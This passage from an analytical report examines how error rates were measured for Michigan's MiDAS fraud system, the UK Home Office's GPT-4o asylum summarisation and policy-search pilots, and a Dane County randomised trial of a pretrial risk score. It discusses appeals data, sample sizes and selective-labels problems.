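| All except those based on new or late information | 37% |
| The same, but also excusing wage averaging | 3% |

The lowest figure understates the errors. An agency's policy can be wrong even when staff follow it, and a quarterly average does not establish what someone earned in a particular week, let alone that she lied about it. The 37 per cent is the best of the three for judging decisions on the file as it stood, although staff might have obtained some of the new information earlier if they had contacted the claimant before accusing her.

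Reviewers reversed wage-averaging findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which the agency said was often difficult to get. A reversal therefore did not prove that the claimant was innocent, and some of these claimants may have worked in weeks when they reported no earnings.

The review also took place under political and legal pressure. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the governor's office had at first maintained that state law barred reopening cases more than a year old, and that the Department of Labor disagreed. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, campaigned for a full review, and claimants were suing. Officials who wanted to end the scandal had a reason to reverse doubtful findings, especially as the agency owed refunds in only 13 per cent of the interim reversals, at an average of about $800. But the agency also had a reason to uphold its findings,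 because it was judging its own work and each reversal could help the people who were suing it for damages. Nobody can tell from the totals which pressure was stronger. A second set of reviewers, given a random sample of the same files without the first reviewers' conclusions, could at least have measured the reviewer noise.

The re-review covered the whole caseload, so its results did not depend on which claimants had appealed. Because the caseload included only fraud findings, and not any fraud that MiDAS missed, the re-review could measure false accusations but not the system's overall error rate.

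### What appeals alone would have shown

Appeals had resolved another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, or about 7 per cent of the total when combined with the 62,784 that nobody appealed. With appeals alone, the share of wrong findings could have been anywhere in a range 93 percentage points wide, by the calculation used above for unappealed Medicare denials.

Many claimants did not appeal because they did not know about the finding. Teddy Broe's notices went to an online account that he had stopped using when his benefits ended, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency took his tax refunds, rejected his appeal as late, and eventually decided in his favour. The notices stated the 30-day limit but did not mention that claimants could appeal late for good cause. A state audit also found that the agency needed to explain its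 accusations better, FOX 17 reported in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges affirmed 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed. The other 92 per cent were reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency. On this basis, WDET's *Levin* (2016) states that the computer was wrong in more than 90 per cent of appealed cases, but a finding that was modified or sent back may have been partly right.

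An evaluator who applied the 92 per cent figure to every fraud finding would have overestimated the reversal rate for unappealed findings by 22 percentage points. The evaluator might also have blamed the fraud software for a wider problem, since judges affirmed only 21 per cent of the agency's decisions in non-fraud cases.

The *number* of successful appeals, by contrast, would have understated the errors. If 92 per cent of the 4,955 resolved appeals ended in the claimant's favour, that is about 4,560 findings, fewer than a tenth of all those that appeals and the re-review undid. A count of judges' reversals would also miss some corrections. Grant Bauserman, for example, protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund before concluding that he had been entitled to his benefits.

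The judges' written decisions were far more informative than the totals. The Detroit Free Press obtained some of them, and Government Technology carries its article as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. In April 2014, more than fifteen months before the shutdown, one judge blamed a false accusation on a "glitch" in MiDAS. The claimant had hidden nothing, since he had correctly reported that he quit his job and the agency had denied him benefits for that reason. In January 2015 another judge explained that MiDAS could not read faxed forms once they were scanned into a separate filing system. Anyone who read a few dozen such decisions could have found a serious fault without knowing how common it was.

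### Did human involvement halve the error rate?

Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the computer's findings and 44 per cent of those referred to investigators. The two groups contained different cases, so the difference in reversal rates may not be due to the investigators.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases that later involved both staff and contact with the claimant. If the computer's group contained more people who had never replied, it also contained more files with no evidence of intent. Reviewers would probably reverse the findings in those files whether a computer or an investigator had made them. Suppose that, in both groups, reviewers reversed 95 per cent of findings against people who had not replied and 30 per cent of findings against those who had. If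 85 per cent of the computer's group and 22 per cent of the investigators' group had not replied, the reversal rates would be 85 and 44 per cent, even though the investigators had made no difference. The assumed figures are invented, but the published totals don't rule them out.

The agency may also have separated the two groups poorly. In May 2017 it counted about 28,000 findings with staff involvement, but the final count is 22,589, while the automated group is much larger than the first batch. The final announcement does not explain the change. Individual cases could be hard to sort. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, but the system log marked the decisive steps "batch", meaning MiDAS had performed them, and they took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

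Even when a human examiner was involved, their review might have added little to the system's decision. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step in the log, yet the district court found that the logic trees had required a fraud finding because she did not return the questionnaire. The agency had sent it to an address where she said she no longer lived. CSG, a consultant on the project, had recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions, but it also proposed that any examiner who disagreed should need a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree with the system.

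The comparison could also understate what investigators achieved. When an investigator cleared someone, there was no fraud finding to re-review, so the 44 per cent excludes every false accusation investigators prevented and any real fraud they missed.

To isolate the effect of automation, an evaluator would need data on every case that MiDAS flagged, including those that staff cleared. The data should show why each case went to an investigator, what evidence was on file, whether the claimant had replied, and who or what performed each step. Reviewers could then re-decide similar cases without knowing whether the computer or staff had made the original finding. Comparing cases flagged shortly before and after August 2015 might also help, if the agency changed little else at the time. The most reliable method would have been to assign flagged cases randomly to the computer or an examiner, much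 as a Wisconsin trial randomised judges' access to a risk score. Even this would not show how well investigators find fraud without the software, because MiDAS would have flagged every case.

### The lawsuits

A first federal lawsuit sought changes in the agency's practices but no damages. In a February 2017 settlement, the state agreed to stop collecting money on the disputed findings and to report on the review for two years (Detroit Free Press, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, 2017). The agency also agreed to obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

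In *Cahoo*, the second federal case, claimants sought damages from officials and contractors. The district court refused to certify a class action and dismissed most of the officials. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to the last two officials (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, FindLaw). It held that the notices and appeal procedures in the four remaining plaintiffs' cases had not violated clearly established law, but it did not decide whether they were constitutional. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

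The case also shows why an admission can be a poor label for test data. Mendyk maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake. But after the agency billed her for more than $32,000, and while she was bankrupt, she signed a consent judgment that admitted fraud and set her debt at $6,793.70. A developer who treated that admission as ground truth would count MiDAS's finding as correct.

Claimants obtained money through the state courts. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3, in Bauserman's case, that people could sue the state for damages if it took their property without due process. The legislature then set aside $20 million for a settlement (MIRS News, *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit*, 2022). The deadlines for the class settlement fell in early April 2023 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines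 approach in early April*, 2023).

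## The UK Home Office pilots of AI tools in asylum decisions

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses AI to help caseworkers read the evidence before they decide, whereas Michigan's software made fraud findings by itself. In 2024 the Home Office tested two tools on real claims, compared the results with those of caseworkers who worked without them, and concluded that the tools had not affected the quality of decisions. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect and staff had removed the faulty AI summaries before any caseworker used them.

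### The two tools

An asylum interview can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses this transcript into a short document. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in particular countries. In a hypothetical case, a Sudanese teacher tells his interviewer that a militia detained him for helping striking colleagues. His caseworker could use the summarisation tool to refresh her memory of his account, and the search tool to look up how the authorities in Sudan treat activists.

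Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The tools write new text instead of retrieving existing passages, so they can leave out or reframe an important fact.

The organisation dates the full rollout of the search tool to July 2025 and that of the summary tool to April 2026. In a written answer to Parliament on 20 April 2026, titled *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris (2026) stated that the summary tool had "not yet been rolled out operationally". Eight days later, in a second answer with the same title, Norris (2026) announced that it had become operational on 27 April. Caseworkers now have both tools.

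### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the basic figures.

| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
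| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office ran each pilot in two decision-making units that it chose because they were available, and it accepts that they may not represent other units. It does not say that it assigned caseworkers at random to the groups with and without a tool, so those who had a tool may have been quicker or more experienced to begin with.

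The summary tool cut the time spent reviewing transcripts by 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, which implies about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. The search tool saved 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers logged these times themselves. In the search pilot, the two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and grounds for claiming asylum, so easier claims probably don't explain the saving. The Home Office reports no such comparison for the summary pilot.

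The savings also exclude the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before a caseworker received it. A full estimate would include that time or measure what happens without these checks.

Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the first survey about the summary tool, 77 per cent felt it helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. About six people, or 23 per cent, were not fully confident in the summaries. In his answer of 20 April, Norris listed that 23 per cent under "Error Rates", but it measures confidence. A caseworker who has forgotten that the teacher mentioned his detention can be fully confident in a summary that omits it.

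### Could the spot check have found a difference?

Staff tested decision quality by reviewing a "dip-sample" of decisions from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality assessments. Similar proportions were "sustained" in both groups, and the Home Office concluded from this that neither tool had made decisions better or worse. It did not publish the number of decisions checked, the proportions sustained, or a definition of "sustained".

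A small sample can easily produce similar proportions even when a tool does harm. Suppose that a share *p* of decisions would pass the check without the tool, and that staff check *n*₁ decisions made with it and *n*₂ made without it. If the evaluator accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the smallest difference the check can reliably detect is roughly:

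Detectable difference = 2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

If 90 per cent of decisions would normally pass, checking every logged case in the summary pilot would have revealed an effect of the tool only if it changed the pass rate by about 10 percentage points or more.

| Share that would normally pass | Every summary case checked (334 and 95) | Every search case checked (270 and 214) | 30 checked in each group |
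|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8 points | 6 points | 17 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 8 points | 22 points |
| 54% | 16 points | 13 points | 36 points |

Which row applies depends on what "sustained" means. In the Home Office's routine quality checks, about 94 per cent of decisions avoid the worst score, but only about 54 per cent count as satisfactory. Which column applies depends on the sample size, which is unpublished. A dip-sample usually covers only a fraction of cases, so the last column may be the closest to the truth.

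The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026) reports that 135,151 people received an initial decision in 2025. At that volume, even a rise of 3 percentage points in wrong decisions would affect about 4,000 people a year. To reliably detect a rise from 6 to 9 per cent, staff would have had to check about 1,200 decisions from each group, several times as many as the pilots logged.

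Even these calculations overstate how much the pilots can show, because they treat every decision as independent. The 95 comparison cases in the summary pilot came from only 15 caseworkers in each phase, so one unusually careless or careful caseworker could have shifted the result.

The Home Office adds that none of the reasons for failed decisions related to the summary tool. But a reviewer who noticed that a refusal left out the teacher's detention would probably record a failure to consider evidence. She could trace that failure to the tool only by comparing the summary with the transcript.

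The pilot results do not suggest that the tools made decisions worse. They are better read as ruling out a large drop in quality, if staff checked enough decisions to establish even that. The Home Office says in its summary of findings that the tools "did not appear" to affect quality, but in its conclusion it drops that qualification for the summary tool.

### Removing the failures before the test

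The technical specialists judged 9 per cent of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and caseworkers handled those claims without a summary. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with specialist review of every summary. It could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary, which is the main risk of using the tool.

Leaving the bad summaries in would have made the test more realistic, but the spot check would probably still have missed the harm. If a third of those summaries had led to a wrong decision that the caseworker would otherwise have got right, the share of wrong decisions would have risen by 3 percentage points, well below the smallest figure in the table. Evaluators need far fewer cases to find the tool's mistakes by comparing summaries with transcripts than by looking for the mistakes' effect on decisions.

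Removing the failed summaries may also have made the two groups less comparable. If the tool does worse on long or confused interviews, the remaining summaries came disproportionately from simpler claims, while the comparison group kept its difficult ones. That could make the tool look faster and safer than it is.

Since the rollout, specialists have checked only a sample of summaries. Of the 203 they examined, 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed, according to freedom of information replies reported in Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Summaries that fail or raise concerns go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Those 30 are 15 per cent of the 203. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that both rates are significantly higher than the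 pilot's 9 per cent.

They are higher, but the specialists may have been counting different things. In the pilot, the specialists removed summaries for missing information as well as for inaccuracy. In live use, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for orientation or scores 2 or below for consistency. The marking form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot make a summary fail. The live test is therefore looser about omissions than the pilot was, and may be stricter about usefulness. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, sampling error alone gives the 15 per cent a margin of about 5 points either way.

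Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3 per cent of all summaries, assuming the tool produced about 70,000 in four months. It based that figure on the average number of cases the Home Office handles each month. The Home Office has not disclosed the actual number, and 70,000 seems high given that 135,151 people received initial decisions in the whole of 2025. But even if there were only 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 1 per cent. The size of the sample matters more than the percentage checked when measuring an error rate, and 203 summaries are enough for a rough estimate. But checking so few does little as a safeguard, because nearly all faulty summaries go straight to caseworkers.

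Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 5 per cent of 20,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers would have had a thousand to report. A developer who relied on user complaints would have concluded that the tool rarely fails.

The search tool now gets less scrutiny than the summary tool. In April Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

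### What the quality scores count

The pilots' spot check relied on a five-point scale. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) gives the scale's definitions and the results of routine sampling in the year to October 2025, when reviewers scored 3,040 decisions.

| Score | Definition | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Less than 20% minor errors | 39% |
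| QS2 | 20% or more minor errors | 15% |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
| QS4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome is "probably correct" | 18% |
| QS5 | At least one fail error, and the outcome is "probably wrong" or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 6% |

The Home Office treats QS5 as incorrect and the other four scores as correct, which gives an error rate of 6 per cent. But 24 per cent of decisions had at least one fail error, which the Home Office defines as an error that leaves an outcome that "cannot necessarily be relied upon". If significant errors are also counted, the rate is 46 per cent. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) uses this broader definition and reports a rate of 42 per cent for the year to May 2025.

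The choice matters for an AI tool that summarises evidence. If the summaries led caseworkers to overlook more facts, but reviewers still thought most of the outcomes were probably right, the extra mistakes would appear as QS3 and QS4 scores and the 6 per cent figure would barely change. That figure can also include decisions with the right outcome, because a serious safeguarding error is enough for a QS5.

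The scores may be unreliable. Inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory (QS1 or QS2), while the Home Office calculated 62 per cent for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' work, but in several units they did not. Where they did, only 38 per cent of the checks on decisions gave a satisfactory score. Technical specialists also decided which summaries were good enough for the pilot.

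In a separate internal exercise in August and September 2025, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team examined 47 grants of asylum and found that 37 (79 per cent) lacked enough evidence for a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect. The Chief Inspector calls this a limited exercise. Missing evidence also does not prove that an applicant was not a refugee, because the interviewer may not have asked the right questions. Even so, appeals would never expose any errors in these grants.

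### From 6 per cent to 36 per cent

Tribunal judges allowed 36 per cent of the asylum and protection appeals they decided between October and December 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The figure for April to June 2026 was 39 per cent, according to a later edition (2026). The newsletter article *A quick one from me on the stats* compares the Home Office's 6 per cent figure with results like these and calls it "unrealistically generous".

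As at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, the two rates have different denominators. The Home Office's rate is a share of all sampled decisions, while the tribunal's is a share of only the refusals that reached a judge's ruling. Converting the tribunal's rate into a share of all decisions requires four figures. In 2025, 58 per cent of initial decisions were refusals. According to the National Audit Office, 68 per cent of refused people appealed in 2024–25, although the Home Office warned that its data on this were poor. Judges ruled on 49 per cent of the asylum appeals that concluded between July and September 2025, and allowed 39 per cent of the appeals they ruled on.

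0.58 × 0.68 × 0.49 × 0.39 ≈ 0.075

Judges therefore overturned the equivalent of about 7.5 per cent of initial decisions, which is close to 6 per cent. This figure is approximate because the calculation mixes different periods, but it removes most of the apparent gap between 6 and 36 per cent.

Another 37 per cent of asylum appeals ended because one side withdrew. Sometimes the applicant gives up, and sometimes the Home Office withdraws its refusal so that it can decide again. The published statistics do not separate the two. If the Home Office had been the side that withdrew in every one of these cases, the share of initial decisions undone would rise from 7.5 to about 22 per cent.

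The longer record points towards the upper end of that range. The Home Office reports that, for claims made between 2007 and 2020, the grant rate after appeals and reconsiderations averaged 21 percentage points higher than at the initial decision. If 40 per cent of applicants succeeded at first and 61 per cent in the end, more than a third of the refusals were later reversed. In a newer edition of the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?*, the gap ranges from 8 to 29 points for claims made between 2007 and 2022. The gap is smaller for the most recent years partly because many appeals are unfinished.

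Withdrawn refusals may be better evidence of error than judges' rulings, because the Home Office sometimes records why it withdrew them. A specialist unit reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach the tribunal. According to the Chief Inspector, 74 per cent of the refusals it withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed. An evaluator who kept only appeals that ended in a ruling would discard this evidence.

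### New evidence, delay and changing countries

A judge who allows an appeal may have evidence that the caseworker did not have. The average asylum appeal that ended in late 2025 had taken 63 weeks, and by spring 2026 the average was 72. Suppose a caseworker refused the Sudanese teacher's claim in January 2025. By his hearing in mid-2026, he has a medical report on his scars, and the fighting has spread to his home town. The judge allows the appeal, even though the refusal may have been defensible and the interview summary accurate.

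Delay can affect the outcome even without new evidence about persecution. The National Audit Office says that an applicant who waits for years is more likely to have established a life in the UK, which can change the result. Official guidance on which countries are safe may also change before the hearing.

Such changes can have a large effect. The Home Office granted 98 per cent of Syrian claims decided in 2024 and 9 per cent of those decided in 2025, after the fall of the Assad government. A policy search tool that correctly summarised the guidance on Syria in November 2024 would appear badly wrong if an evaluator scored its answers against decisions made a year later. To avoid this, the evaluator would need to save the guidance in force on the day of each search.

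Appeal judges also differ. *Inconsistency in Asylum Appeal Adjudication* (Gill, Rotter and colleagues, 2015) found signs that the genders of the judge and the appellant, and where the appellant lived, influenced British appeal outcomes. Where appellants live also affects which lawyers they can reach, so the judges may not be responsible for all of the regional difference. The New York grant rates gave firmer evidence of disparity because cases there were assigned to judges more nearly at random. But if the judge's gender does affect results, some appeals in the 36 per cent would have failed before a different judge, and a label taken from a single ruling includes that reviewer noise.

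### The missing link between decisions and appeals

An evaluator could still learn something by comparing appeals against decisions made with a tool to appeals against decisions made without one, since delay and new evidence should affect both groups about equally. The Home Office would first need to link each appeal to the original decision and to a record of whether the caseworker used the tool.

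The Chief Inspector found that after the Home Office moved to a new casework system called Atlas, it could no longer tell decision-making units how their refusals had fared on appeal. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office and the tribunal have begun to link their data but share no unique case number, and there is no formal process for learning from successful appeals. Norris (2026) told Parliament in January that the Home Office's plan to improve casework included "feedback loops" from appeals.

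Even with better records, the 2024 pilots would have been too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference in appeal outcomes. At the 2025 rates of refusal, appeal and judicial ruling, the 334 summary cases would eventually produce about 65 rulings and the 95 comparison cases about 18. With so few rulings, an evaluator could reliably detect a difference in appeal success rates only if it were about 36 percentage points or more. Now that all caseworkers have the tool, there are far more cases but no obvious comparison group. The Home Office would have had one if it had first introduced the tool in randomly chosen units.

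### Does it matter that a human decides?

The Home Office's main defence is that its caseworkers decide every claim. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information and "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Norris assured Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence in a claim before deciding it.

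If caseworkers read the transcript, a bad summary should cause little harm, because they will find any missing fact there. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the tools shape what caseworkers see, and that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the AI's text against the original. Reading a transcript is a different task from checking a summary against it. The summaries in the pilot also gave no references to the transcript, which made checking slower.

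Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved come from reviewing the transcript, and argues that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes too far, since people can read a long document faster once they know roughly what it contains. But the pilot's time logs cannot show whether people read the transcript faster or skipped parts of it.

Caseworkers have reasons to skip reading the text behind a summary. In the Chief Inspector's survey of July 2025, 84 per cent of the 252 respondents thought that senior managers put quantity before quality. Staff who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months. In interviews after the pilot, none of the caseworkers felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but a caseworker who never saw a fact would struggle to notice how its absence affected the decision.

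Inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters without permission. If caseworkers in a comparison group do the same, an evaluator will unknowingly compare two kinds of AI instead of AI with no AI, and will probably underestimate the effect of both.

The Home Office could test its defence by giving caseworkers practice files in which the summary leaves out a decisive fact, asking them to decide the claims as usual, and counting how many find the fact in the transcript. A comparison group would receive the same files without summaries. The Home Office would learn more about the value of human review from a few hundred such decisions than it did from the pilots, because every summary would contain an omission to catch.

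## The Wisconsin trial that randomised a pretrial risk score

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, bail judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a computer-generated risk score in a randomly selected half of hearings, and researchers compared those hearings with the other half. The Home Office does not say that it chose at random which caseworkers received its AI tools.

Anyone arrested and held in Dane County soon appears before a court commissioner, whom the researchers call a judge. The judge chooses mainly between a *signature bond*, which costs the arrestee nothing, and *cash bail*, a sum the arrestee must deposit before leaving jail. The risk score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), predicts whether someone released before trial will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent crime. A second formula combines these predictions with local policy to recommend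 a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge may ignore the recommendation.

The PSA is simple enough to work out by hand from the points table in Imai's (2025) lecture slides, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He gets three points for a charge already pending, one for an earlier misdemeanour conviction, one for a court date he missed last year and two for being under 23. These seven points give him a re-arrest score of 5 out of 6. The formula does not use race or gender.

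### Outcomes that nobody can see

To check the judge's decision, a researcher would like to know what the 21-year-old would do on a signature bond. If he gets one, the records will show whether he was arrested again. If he gets cash bail and cannot pay, he stays in jail, and nobody learns what he would have done on a signature bond. Even if he pays and leaves, he may behave differently because he has money at stake.

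This is the *selective labels problem*, in which past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. As a result, the Dane County data are missing half of the possible results.

| Judge's decision | No new arrest if given a signature bond | New arrest if given a signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Correct (visible) | False negative (visible) |
| Cash bail | False positive, or unnecessary bail (hidden) | Correct (hidden) |

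The *misclassification rate* is the share of all cases that are false negatives or false positives. It measures prediction mistakes, so it is not an error rate in Fischman's legal sense. A judge who releases someone at low risk has made a defensible decision even if that person is arrested again the following week.

An evaluator cannot safely infer the missing outcomes from the observed ones, because judges act on information that the records omit. Suppose judges release young men with this shoplifter's record only when a parent comes to the hearing and promises to get them to court. A model trained on those releases would classify such men as low-risk and recommend releasing even those whose parents stayed away. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats the missing outcome labels as indeterminate and discusses methods for imputing them, but an imputed label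 depends on an assumption about people whose behaviour nobody observed.

The visible half also has flaws. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a bail decision and actual release are separate steps. Some people with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. If they have no new arrest, the table counts their signature bonds as correct.

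### Comparing an algorithm with strict and lenient judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues avoided much of the problem without running an experiment. They used bail records from New York City, where judges differ in how many defendants they release, and trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would misbehave.

Suppose that lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judges release 800, of whom 150 miss court. The algorithm ranks the lenient judges' 900 releases by risk and selects the riskiest 100 to jail instead. That leaves 800 releases, the same number as the strict judges. If 60 of those 100 missed court, then 120 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 150 for the strict judges. The researcher knows how all 900 people behaved, including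 the 100 the algorithm would jail, so the comparison doesn't depend on unobserved outcomes.

The method requires strict and lenient judges to receive similar cases, which random assignment provides, as it roughly did among New York's asylum judges. It also requires lenient judges to be no better than strict ones at judging defendants' risk. The algorithm keeps the 100 detentions that the lenient judges already ordered, so if they chose those 100 unusually well, the algorithm's results will look better than they should. The method cannot test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judges do.

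The outcome must also be the one judges are trying to prevent. A judge who jails a man for threatening a witness will seem mistaken to a researcher who counts only missed court dates.

In one policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Both figures assume that the algorithm's ranking replaces the judges' decisions. When judges can ignore the algorithm, its accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether it improves their decisions.

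### What the trial changed

In Dane County, a computer calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in every case, but the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received it in half of them. Danser, Greiner and colleagues followed the cases for two years and reported the results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). When judges had the score, their decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a re-arrest score of 5, 58 per cent received signature bonds when the judge didn't have the score, compared with 45 per cent when the judge did.

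Those changes had no detectable effect on what defendants did afterwards. The re-arrest rate was 28 per cent with the score and 27 per cent without it, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent re-arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The county stopped randomising four years before the final report. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) wrote in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that judges would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

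Re-arrest rates alone do not show whether judges made better decisions, because a score could reduce re-arrests simply by leading judges to jail more people, many of them unnecessarily. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines decisions and outcomes together, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

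Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when they did not see it and 76 per cent when they did. The share of people given cash bail barely changed, because judges who saw the recommendation imposed cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it did not.

### Measuring a change without knowing the starting point

Imai's slides contain the counts needed to work through the main argument. The re-arrest rate is slightly higher in the slides than in the published article (28 per cent against 25), so the results below are approximate.

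| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first row contains the false negatives, which fell by 1.1 percentage points. The third row contains any false positives, which could be anywhere from none to all of the people who got cash bail. The misclassification rate of judges without the score could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 48 per cent.

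The *change* in false positives is easier to find. Let *s* be the share of arrestees who would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Because chance alone divided the cases, *s* is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. In each group, these people either got a signature bond, and are in the second row, or got cash bail, and are false positives. If *F*₀ and *F*₁ are the shares of false positives without and with the score:

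*s* = 52.4% + *F*₀

*s* = 53.1% + *F*₁

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *F*₁ − *F*₀ = −0.7 percentage points. False positives fell by 0.7 points, although *s*, *F*₀ and *F*₁ all remain unknown. (The published article reverses a sign when it explains this step, but its formal theorem is correct.)

Together, the two changes reduced misclassification by about 1.7 percentage points. The sampling error on that simple difference is about 7 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but this overstates their precision, because a sample of this size could reliably detect only a change of about 10 points. Including all the trial's cases would lower that threshold to nearer 7 points.

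The subtraction also assumes that the score affects arrestees only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But the recommendation covered supervision as well, and judges could add monitoring or drug tests to a signature bond. If judges who saw the score supervised people more closely, *s* would differ between the groups. A defence lawyer who saw the score might also have told the client about it. The researchers analysed only first arrests to reduce the risk that seeing scores in some cases would affect how judges decided others.

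A benefits office could use the same subtraction. Suppose it gave examiners an AI tool for a random half of claims, and reviewers then checked a random sample of denials from each half. The share of claimants who do not qualify is the same in both halves, so if correct denials rose by two percentage points as a share of all claims, wrongful grants must have fallen by two points, even though nobody checked the grants. The reviewers would still have to agree about who qualifies, which is much harder than looking up whether someone had a new arrest.

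### The algorithm on its own

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have compared with the judges. Cases where the judge and the recommendation agree don't affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. In the group without the score, they disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, so the outcome under a signature bond is known. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation, so that outcome is unknown.

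Suppose 60 of the 195 had a new arrest, an invented figure that is close to the rate for everyone on a signature bond. The PSA would then have avoided those 60 false negatives and added 135 false positives, and the rest of the comparison would depend on the 89.

| PSA's mistakes compared with the judge's | If none of the 89 would have a new arrest | If all 89 would |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 60 fewer | 29 more |
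| False positives | 46 more | 135 more |
| Total | 14 fewer | 164 more |

In this example the PSA imposes more unnecessary bail whatever the truth about the 89, but its total could be anywhere from slightly lower to much higher than the judge's. Adding the other half of the trial, in which judges saw the score, narrows this range because fewer of the outcomes needed to assess the PSA are hidden. Those judges imposed cash bail against the score's advice in 7.4 per cent of cases, compared with 9.4 per cent for judges who did not see it.

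Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the judges, with no clear difference in false negatives. For re-arrest, its total misclassification rate was significantly higher than the judges' among non-white arrestees, but not overall. Averages like these can hide differences in skill between judges.

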